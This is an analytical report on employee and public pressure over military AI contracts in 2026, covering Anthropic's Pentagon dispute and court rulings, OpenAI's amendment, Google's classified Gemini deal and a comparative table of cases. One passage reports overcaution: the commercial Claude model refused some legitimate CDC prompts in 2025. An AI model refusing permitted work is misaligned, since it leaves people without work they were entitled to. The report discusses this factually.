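The founders' commitments are the best-supported explanation. In a January essay, published before Hegseth's ultimatum, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments. He could not have backed down after that without losing much credibility. Anthropic also told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", though a company would say something like this in a lawsuit whatever its motives. The essay may also have been partly a bargaining move, since the talks had already begun, and Michael accused Anthropic of using the talks for its own public relations.

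Staff pressure played a less visible part, if any. The court's account mentions no petition, walkout or threat of resignation at Anthropic before the refusal. Managers may have expected protests if they accepted the Pentagon's terms, because people who join a company known for its work on AI safety are likely to care about such limits. In a memo to employees on 27 February, later published by the news site The Information, Amodei gave the company's red lines as one reason for the Pentagon's hostility. This suggests he thought his staff supported them, but it is weak evidence that he feared their reaction.

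Anthropic's legal structure probably made the refusal easier without causing it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns, which gives them some legal protection if they turn away revenue. But OpenAI's commercial company has the same legal form, and it signed. No public account describes Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as having played a part in the decision.

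A commercial motive is harder to believe. Anthropic gained users after the refusal, but two days before it, Hegseth had threatened to cut the company off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Managers could hardly have counted on app downloads to make up for that.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael's best evidence was a meeting on 4 December where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone, so this is a serious objection.

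Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, put the case more moderately. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a critical technology leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on. Trump and Hegseth also argued that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the military fights. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had said much the same in 2019, when he refused to drop the army headset contract.

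Amodei replied that Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon "makes military decisions" and had never objected to a particular operation. Michael cited an Anthropic executive who, in a conversation with another supplier, had questioned Claude's use in one operation. But Michael identified no attempt to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

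Anthropic has the better argument about fixed limits. A restriction that both sides know about before signing is different from a veto over operations, and a customer who dislikes it can buy elsewhere. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. The government's case would be stronger if Claude had no substitute, or if Anthropic had insisted on deciding exceptions during combat. Even then, it would justify ending the contract or compelling supply, but not forbidding unrelated companies to deal with Anthropic.

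### The California ruling

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different statutes, so the company filed challenges in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, U.S. District Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She had to apply a 2010 law about the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin held that Congress had aimed the law at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

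The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it couldn't, and the government didn't rebut it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgements into a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each model before use and decides when to install a new one. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could no longer trust the company.

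Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. The restrictions had been in place for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern. Officials' statements also supported this conclusion, because Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and Michael had listed its hostility "through the press" among the reasons for the higher risk. Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, and that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. Its rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it.

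But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

### The appeals court ruling

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, which Hegseth had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the court refused to suspend it while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of having judges manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war.

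In May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao asked whether they could second-guess Hegseth. Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 25 September they upheld the designation over Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

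A contract term can't shut a model down, so the worry about a shutdown makes more sense if it is about training. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and some refusals might appear only in rare situations that nobody has tested. Something similar happened in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. But the Pentagon used a different version, and any company's model might refuse unexpectedly, so this risk, though real, is a poor reason to single out Anthropic.

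The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, holding that the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, not from its speech (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Timing can't settle this, because Anthropic refused the terms and published its refusal on the same day. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, since he threatened the designation two days before Amodei's statement and made it conditional on the contract. The public attacks on the company's ideology support Lin, as does the ban on contractors, which didn't help the Pentagon get better terms. The refusal may well have prompted some response, and Anthropic's publicity may well have made it harsher.

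Henderson read the 2018 statute narrowly. In her view, it covers suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data or otherwise manipulate it, and its history concerns hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The law professor Kevin Frazier argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words point to other threats. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand.

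Anthropic had unusually broad outside support in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Former military service secretaries, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs on its side. Thayer filed the only outside brief for the government.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not answered by mid-November. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and courts grant few such requests.

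A win in court may come too late for Anthropic to recover its Pentagon work. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest that month, Constantin reported. Other suppliers had therefore taken over most of the work before the appeals court ruled. But the government was still interested in Anthropic in April, when White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. By then the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to use the model.

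### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the government acted against Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. By 3 March he had told staff that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and was amending the contract (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

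The first version had some language about surveillance, but no explicit ban on using OpenAI's models to monitor Americans. Altman and Katrina Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, described three additions:

- The contract will bar OpenAI's systems from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It will describe this ban as "consistent with" the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, and two laws on intelligence work, from 1947 and 1978.
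- The contract will explicitly restrict the use of commercially purchased data, such as phone location records.
- Defence intelligence agencies, including the NSA, may not use OpenAI's services unless the two sides modify the contract again.

The meaning of "consistent with" determines how much the first addition restricts. If the phrase means only that the ban should follow those laws, the ban forbids only what was already illegal. If the ban stands on its own, it also rules out some surveillance that the law permits, such as monitoring an American under a court order. The word "intentionally" creates another gap, because an agency could collect Americans' data while looking for something else, a possibility that had worried Anthropic.

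The other two additions probably do restrict lawful uses. The government's purchase of personal data is a legal grey area, so an explicit limit on it goes further than a promise to obey the law. Excluding the intelligence agencies matters even more, because they are the most likely to want a model for surveillance and could lawfully have used one. The exclusion can be lifted later, but only if OpenAI agrees.

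Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the new text "a significant improvement" on surveillance but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons. Other legal experts doubted that anyone could enforce the restrictions. Some staff and outside analysts wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and share their conclusions with concerned employees. This was a sensible request, because other parts of a contract can qualify the phrases quoted from it.

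Altman defended OpenAI by saying it had been trying to "de-escalate things and avoid a much worse outcome". He can point to the amendment as evidence that a company can win limits by signing first and negotiating afterwards. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, thought the AI companies should have stood together but had let the government "play them off against one another". Both may be right. Anthropic had reportedly asked for similar guarantees on surveillance, so its refusal and the publicity around it may have helped OpenAI get them. But if OpenAI had also refused on 27 February, the Pentagon would have had one fewer replacement for Claude.

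The amendment also weakens the government's claim that it could not accept limits from a supplier. Either the Pentagon gave up some lawful uses within days, or it thought the new wording would not prevent anything it wanted to do.

### What made OpenAI go back

Several kinds of pressure built up between 27 February and 3 March, and others came later:

1. Many OpenAI employees signed an open letter in support of Anthropic, as did employees of Google.
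2. Some researchers criticised the deal under their own names. Aidan McLaughlin posted that he did not think it "was worth it", and nearly 500,000 people viewed the post, by X's count.
3. Users boycotted ChatGPT, and Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store charts for the first time.
4. Outside critics accused OpenAI of undercutting Anthropic, and somebody chalked criticism on the pavement outside its San Francisco offices.
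5. Altman announced the amendment.
6. On 13 March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic at the appeals court.

At least one senior employee also resigned over the deal. Nolan listed no resignations when she described the backlash on 3 March, so this one probably came too late to have caused the amendment.

The backlash very likely caused OpenAI to revise the agreement. Altman said the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", a damaging admission about a contract he had announced days earlier. He might have revised the rushed agreement anyway, but probably not so quickly or so publicly. The effects of staff and user pressure are much harder to separate, since both came over the same few days. Employees had a specific demand about the contract, but OpenAI's managers could also see within hours how many users were leaving.

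On the scale of outcomes this is a narrowing, and it came quickly compared with the earlier cases. It did not change the terms on weapons, although the open letter had supported Anthropic's position on both issues. The rules on weapons may now change without a change to the contract. In June, Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave Hegseth 90 days to update the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The memorandum also directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies.

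OpenAI would have trouble enforcing even the surveillance terms. Constantin reported that, under the June memorandum, a supplier needs the government's approval before it disables, degrades or modifies a model that the military depends on. If OpenAI found that an agency was using such a model to spy on Americans, it could complain or go to court, but it could not cut the agency off, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200, without the government's approval.

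## Google's classified AI agreement and the resignations that followed, 2026

Less than two months after OpenAI renegotiated its terms with the Pentagon, Google signed an agreement that reportedly gives the military more freedom than OpenAI's does. More than 600 Google employees had asked the company not to sign. Google has kept the agreement, though at least four people have since resigned over its military work, including Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who published a long account of how he had tried to stop the deal.

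### What Google agreed to

Google and the Pentagon signed the agreement on Monday 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). It amends an earlier $200 million contract for unclassified work, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026), and lets the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Google confirmed the amendment but didn't publish its terms, which are known mostly from a report by The Information. The quoted phrase came from a single anonymous source, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. It is probably accurate, because the Pentagon's January directive required such a clause and a source also confirmed "all lawful use" to Axios, as reported in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google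 and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

Nolan reports that, under the agreement, Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human control. But Google can't veto how the government uses the model, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Google must also adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*.

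Charlie Bullock, the researcher who had welcomed OpenAI's amended terms on surveillance, told Nolan that if a safeguard inside Gemini blocked something lawful, Google would have to remove it. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Bullock also found no contractual guarantee against domestic surveillance in Google's deal, whereas OpenAI's seemed to contain one. However, OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and other parts may undermine that guarantee.

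On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle on its classified networks (War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). The announcement at first named seven companies and left out Oracle (MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work*, 2026). SpaceX by then included xAI, so Anthropic was the only major American AI laboratory known to have refused the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon said the models would "augment warfighter decision-making", which could cover anything from summarising reports to choosing targets. In July Senator Warren's office criticised the Pentagon for telling Congress and the public too little about how it uses these tools (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026).

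### The staff letter and Google's defence

The employees' letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai became public hours before Google signed the agreement. In it, they warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The signers came from DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions, and included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to L'Orient Today's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* and The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The number of signers later reached about 1,000, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan. About four times as many had signed the Maven letter.

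The letter came too late to have much chance of success. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Google had said in May 2025 that customers could run Gemini on its systems for secret and top-secret work. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Gemini as its chatbot, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Managers had therefore been preparing for this kind of work for at least a year before most of the signers objected.

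Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the work in a memo to staff the day after the signing. He wrote that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies" (The Verge Today, *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*, 2026). *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that the memo didn't directly confirm that Google had signed anything. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues still didn't know about the deal.

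Walker's argument supports working with the military, but it doesn't explain why Google accepted such weak limits. Google could partly defend them by saying that the Pentagon required the "any lawful use" clause, so its only alternative was to refuse and risk the treatment Anthropic got. But OpenAI had obtained some restrictions in March under the same directive.

Managers also reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only "API access", meaning that its software could send requests to Gemini. Google can check such requests for misuse when they come from ordinary commercial customers. Turner guesses that for classified work Google installs servers inside the military's own network, which sends nothing back. He is probably right, since classified networks are cut off from commercial ones. If so, API access would give Google no way to see how the military uses the model.

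According to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review, and the news came out on the day it signed the Gemini deal. Reviewers could assess the contest because it had a specific purpose. Google's principles now require a project's benefits to substantially outweigh its harms, and reviewers can't weigh those if the customer may use the product for any lawful purpose without having to disclose it.

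### Turner's attempt to stop the deal

After federal officers killed Alex Pretti in Minnesota in January, Turner began campaigning for Google to stop selling cloud services to the immigration enforcement agencies involved. In February, when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, he turned to preventing a similar deal at Google. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes what he did over the next two months. The account is valuable because employees rarely document private attempts to influence executives in such detail, but Turner warns that readers can't verify his characterisations and should weight them accordingly.

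Turner didn't think a mass protest would work. Google had already ignored a large petition about immigration contracts, and he judged that it could do without 100 ordinary engineers but not without a few star researchers. So he concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner hoped that Dean would threaten to leave, and that this would influence Google more than hundreds of complaints would.

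Turner first wrote to Dean on 9 February. Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Google Cloud's chief Thomas Kurian and Demis Hassabis, who was then DeepMind's chief executive. Turner says none of them replied.

On 25 February, two days before Anthropic's deadline, Turner was at a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He asked Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, for a public statement, but Bengio's office declined without giving a reason. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade, agreed to seek a statement from the association. Its interim director, Mark Nitzberg, promised to poll members. According to Turner, neither the poll nor the statement came, and one reason Nitzberg gave was that Anthropic had already announced it would not give in.

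Turner thinks fear of the Trump administration partly explains the lack of a statement. This is a guess about other people's motives, and Russell had told the conference that the Pentagon's conduct was an "extortion racket". But the lack of a statement still differed from 2018, when academics publicly backed the Maven protesters.

Turner had more success inside the company. On 26 February he urged colleagues in DeepMind's discussion channel to support Anthropic, and more than 125 added a heart to his message. He then contacted them privately, because he understood that Google disapproved of organising in large channels. Within a day or two, about 250 employees had signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. In March, at Turner's request, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

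The brief may have affected the negotiations. In a passage that Turner quotes, *The New York Times* reported on 18 March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018. A former official told the paper that the employees' brief had added to those concerns. This is better evidence of influence than Turner's own inferences because it comes from people familiar with the Pentagon's side. But it doesn't show that the protests delayed the deal. They may even have made the terms worse, since officials who feared that Google would back out again had a good reason to deny it a veto.

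On 17 March Turner met Dean for lunch with a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an oversight body. Dean didn't take up the suggestion that he lead that body, and Turner won't describe the rest of the conversation. On 1 April Turner messaged Hassabis directly, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. One of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Turner offered to fly to London to answer questions and pointed out that the Pentagon's deadline for new contracts was 8 July. The senior staff didn't reply. Google signed the agreement on 27 April, and Turner found out late that night from a group chat.

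Throughout March, senior managers told Turner that Google's leaders would never accept "all lawful use". Turner circulated a memo predicting that they would, citing Google's government business and its exposure to antitrust enforcement. He was right, but it is unclear from his account whether the managers misled him or misjudged what Pichai would do.

Turner also infers that Dean never threatened to resign, but his evidence, the contract's lack of binding limits, is weak. If a threat from Dean would have produced such limits half the time, which is a guess, their absence would only halve the odds that he made one. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the terms he proposed, so a successful threat would probably have ended the deal instead of improving it.

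Other evidence supports parts of Turner's account. *The New York Times* reported the petition to Dean, and Turner wrote on X in April that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan also said that Google never clearly told staff it was negotiating. Turner is the only source for the private conversations.

In August Dean left Google with several colleagues to found an AI start-up. Pichai tried over several meetings to persuade them to stay, which supports Turner's view that Dean had leverage. Turner wrote that Dean had now honoured his pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked his departure to the Pentagon deal. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes other troubles at DeepMind at the time. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman the same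 week Dean left.

### The people who left

Turner left on 9 June without another job, according to his shorter account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He argued there that Hassabis's "seat at the table" had failed to secure any binding safeguards, and that society should rely on contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws rather than on ethically motivated people standing firm.

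René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, also resigned in June. He said that Google's management had "lost its moral compass" and that his decision had become "unavoidable" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). When Turner published his essay in July, Mayrhofer was the only other person he knew of who had left over the deal.

Two DeepMind researchers then resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch, who had said in April that he was "incredibly ashamed", told the BBC that Google's oversight of military and classified uses was not meaningful or sufficient, EconoTimes reported. Sofia Liguori, the research engineer who had objected to Project Nimbus, resigned on 20 October but had stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public. According to Biddle, she used sick leave and holiday to do so.

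Liguori's reasons for resigning went beyond the classified agreement. She had been working on more efficient electricity grids, and told Breese she now saw this as "building the nice face of the devil". In her resignation letter, she wrote that she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would have a net positive effect on society. The Pentagon deal finally led her to leave, after months of trying to get colleagues to discuss Nimbus.

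The BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but did not say how many. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable use policies and AI Principles, and that employees have ways to raise concerns. Turner's experience is a reason to doubt that those concerns reach anyone who will act on them. Google also didn't address Kirsch's point, since reviewing a contract before signing it is different from overseeing how the customer then uses the product.

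These resignations all came after Google signed the deal, so they can't have influenced the signing. They could still make Google reconsider, but so far only a few departures are known to be connected with the deal, and they are spread over five months. About a dozen people had resigned over Maven by mid-May 2018, before Google announced that it would not renew that contract.

### The lifetime ban on criticism

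Liguori spoke to reporters even though her contract banned her for life from criticising Google. She told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that the risk of a lawsuit was "different". Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that other DeepMind employees in London openly challenged the ban in early November. They warned that it could stop people from speaking out about the dangers of AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

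Google made two concessions. It changed the contracts of new employees, and an executive told UK staff that the company wouldn't enforce the ban on criticising it after leaving. But the clause remains in older contracts, and the researchers want Google to change those too, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google could withdraw an assurance to staff more easily than a contract term, so some people may still stay silent.

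Breese describes the assurance as a U-turn that Liguori helped to force. The timing supports this, since the assurance came about two weeks after her resignation and in the same week as the London employees' complaints. Google says it doesn't apply the ban to former staff, which could mean it never intended to. Even so, departing employees didn't know that, and the change to new contracts is hard to explain without the pressure.

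### The attempt to form a union

On 5 May, a week after the Pentagon deal, DeepMind workers in the UK asked Google to recognise the unions Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU). Recognition would cover about 1,000 staff connected with the London office. Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that DeepMind would be the first frontier AI laboratory with a union.

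The workers wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds. That right would let employees object without resigning, even if Google kept every contract. The CWU said the campaign would include "research strikes", in which staff stop working on core products such as Gemini.

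The CWU said 98% of its members at DeepMind who voted had backed the bid, but this shows little about support among employees who didn't vote. Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionize" and that the request was at a very early stage. The unions gave Google ten working days to recognise them or accept mediation before they would start a formal legal process. Google does not appear to have recognised either union since.

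In November Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, speak to the company's UK staff, according to Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*. New rules had just given unions more access to workplaces. The agreement may help Prospect recruit members, but Google hasn't agreed to bargain with it.

### What had changed since 2018

Many insiders think Google's employees have lost much of the influence they had over Maven. Laura Nolan had blamed layoffs and closed forums. The DeepMind researcher also blamed AI, saying it makes organising harder as it replaces staff across the industry. But Pichai's efforts to keep Dean suggest that the most sought-after researchers still have leverage, although few of them have used it against military contracts.

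Dissent had also become riskier. Google fired about 50 people after the Nimbus protests in 2024, and its lifetime ban on criticism was still in force when it signed the Pentagon deal. Fear of punishment may help explain why fewer people signed the letter in 2026, but many employees didn't know about it. Staff had known about Maven for about three months before Google decided to leave it, while the 2026 letter became public the day Google signed the deal.

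Google could also point to competitors that had accepted similar terms, though this argument was not entirely new. Microsoft and Amazon were already doing military work in 2018, and the Maven protesters had dismissed the argument then. The bigger change was probably the government's treatment of Anthropic. Google drew some criticism and perhaps lost some future contracts when it left Maven, but by April 2026 the government had tried to cut Anthropic off from much of its business for refusing. Google had reason to fear similar treatment, particularly since it also faced antitrust enforcement.

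It is less clear that the money mattered more than in 2018. The $200 million contract is about 13 times what Google expected from its first Maven contract, but very little for a company worth around $3.5 trillion. Google had also hoped in 2018 that a small contract would lead to much larger ones. But by 2026 its managers had removed the weapons pledge and were supplying Gemini across the Pentagon, so withdrawing would have meant abandoning a strategy rather than a single project.

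Google announced that it wouldn't renew the Maven contract about nine months after signing it. Less time has passed since it signed the classified agreement. Google could still change course, but it has given no sign that it will.

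## What the cases show when compared

In six of the eleven best-documented disputes, listed below, a company stopped, narrowed or sold the work after coming under pressure. Google has kept its Gemini agreement. The last column shows how strong the evidence is that pressure changed the decision.

| Case | Levers and other pressure | Outcome | Stated reason | Did it last? | Substitution | Evidence that pressure mattered |
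|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Petition, refusal, resignations, leaks | Non-renewal and new policy | Backlash had hurt the company | Non-renewal did; weapons pledge went in 2025 | Palantir and others | Strong |
| Salesforce, border agency, 2018 | Petition, customers' letter | New policy | Software unrelated to family separation | Staff protested again in 2026 | None needed | Moderate, for the policy only |
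| Microsoft, army headset, 2019 | Petition | No change | Elected governments should get the technology | Left in 2025 after technical failure | Anduril and Rivet | None |
| Chef, immigration agencies, 2019 | Staff objections, deleted code | Non-renewal | Political checks had failed | Not known | Not known | Strong |
| Amazon, police facial recognition, 2020 | Petition, shareholder votes, street protests | Moratorium | Congress needed time to regulate | Extended indefinitely, but FBI use continued | Clearview AI and other specialists | Strong for street protests, weak for staff |
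| Google and Amazon, Project Nimbus, from 2021 | Petition, sit-ins, leaks, shareholder votes | No change | Google: not directed at sensitive military work | Contract continues | None needed | None |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200, 2025 | Leak, sit-in, encampment | Narrowing | No technology for mass surveillance | Yes, so far | Reported plan to move data to Amazon | Strong for the press, uncertain for staff |
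| Capgemini, ICE, 2026 | Press, French politicians | Sale of the subsidiary | Could not control classified work | Yes | Buyer took over the unit | Strong |
| Anthropic, Pentagon terms, 2026 | None visible beforehand | Refused the new terms | AI too unreliable for weapons; surveillance law out of date | Yes | OpenAI and others | Weak |
| OpenAI, Pentagon terms, 2026 | Open letter, users leaving | Narrowing | First deal was rushed | Yes, so far | None known | Strong |
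| Google, classified Gemini, 2026 | Petition, private lobbying, later resignations | No change | Engagement helps democracies | Agreement continues | None needed | None so far |

The companies made limited concessions. Amazon suspended a service that earned it very little from police, and the other five companies each let a contract expire, removed part of it or sold the unit that held it. None cancelled a large contract early.

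Reporters were covering all six disputes before the company gave way, but this doesn't show that press coverage was necessary. A dispute becomes well documented only if reporters cover it, so the pattern would appear even if coverage had no effect. Comparing cases that have a lot in common gives better evidence.

### Three closer comparisons

The clearest comparison is Microsoft before and after August 2025. The customer, the acceptable use policy and the senior managers stayed the same, and staff had already been campaigning for more than a year. The main change between the two reviews was The Guardian's August report. Its detail probably mattered more than the amount of coverage, since AP's earlier story had led only to the review that cleared the company. The Guardian identified the unit, the kind of data and the country where Microsoft stored it, so managers could check specific claims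 against their own terms. The protests also escalated, but only after the second review had begun.

Google in 2018 and 2026 is a weaker comparison because too much changed. The chief executive and the customer were the same, but the size and timing of the protest, Google's rules, the risk of retaliation and the work itself were all different. Maven needed Google's engineers to keep refining software for drone analysts, while Gemini already existed, so employees who objected had less work to withhold. Belfield (2020) had written in *Activism by the AI Community* that employees could lose bargaining power if AI companies moved from research towards implementation. That is a plausible explanation, but this comparison can't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

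OpenAI's amendment offers limited evidence about why Google accepted weaker limits. Both companies signed with the same customer under the same directive, two months apart, and employees objected at both. Less than a week after the government moved against Anthropic, OpenAI said it was amending its contract, so fear of punishment can't fully explain Google's decision.

OpenAI was under more pressure from its users than Google was, since they could switch to Claude in minutes. Leaving Google can mean replacing an email account and a phone, and no comparable boycott seems to have followed the Gemini deal. Altman had also publicly supported Anthropic's limits, which made his own agreement look worse. The Pentagon urgently needed a replacement for Claude in early March, but by the end of April it had several suppliers to choose from. OpenAI may therefore have had more room to bargain than Google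 did.

### How each lever performed

Petitions are the most common tactic, and they came before failures at least as often as successes. Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, classified 150 ethics-related actions by technology workers up to 2021, of which 73 were letters or petitions. Larger petitions may be more likely to succeed. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, studied 25 collective actions over AI between 2010 and 2020, ten of them against specific contracts. They list 5,000 signers for Maven, 500 employees for a petition against Microsoft's ICE contract and 290 for the headset letter. Press counts for Maven and the headset were a little lower, but Maven's was still by far the largest. With only one success on that scale, the number of signatures needed is unknown.

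Boag and colleagues argue that a vocal 1–3% of a company's workers could win in 2017 and 2018, and that companies later learned to accept some bad press and wait. Google's later decisions fit this account. But Microsoft and Salesforce kept their immigration contracts in summer 2018, within weeks of Google backing down over Maven, so some companies were already willing to wait.

Few employees have refused to do the work. Boag and colleagues compare Google's Group of Nine with livestock handlers at an American pork plant, who could halt the production line by leaving the hogs on the trucks. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because Google's engineers were easier to replace. The Chef case, in which Seth Vargo deleted his code, is closer to the pork plant because the deletion interrupted customers' service. It is also the only case in the table where a change soon followed one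 person's action.

Sit-ins changed nothing about Nimbus, and at Microsoft they came before the shut-off but may not have caused it. The largest walkout by technology workers in this period was over Google's handling of sexual harassment, not a sensitive contract. More than 20,000 Google employees walked out in November 2018, and three months later the company ended forced arbitration, a rule that kept employees' complaints out of court. About five times as many people joined the walkout as signed the Maven letter, and walking out is harder for an employee than signing a letter.

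Activists rate disruption highly. In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) asked current and recently departed Google and Microsoft employees to compare 37 kinds of action, four at a time, picking the most and least effective and then the most and least risky. Among forms of protest, they ranked strikes and disruptive workplace protests highest for both effectiveness and risk. The ranking was very stable, with a correlation of 0.92 between random halves of the answers. But only five people completed the full set, all of them had taken part in such actions, and they were rating perceived impact. Similar people would probably give similar answers, but those answers could still be wrong. The Nimbus sit-ins support the risk rating much more than the impact rating.

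The same raters thought that quitting in protest was much more effective than quitting quietly, and only slightly riskier. Employees resigned before Google backed down over Maven, but the resignations over the Gemini deal came too late to affect the signing, and one resignation at Clarifai changed nothing. Judging by these cases, a few resignations can add to a larger campaign but probably can't replace one.

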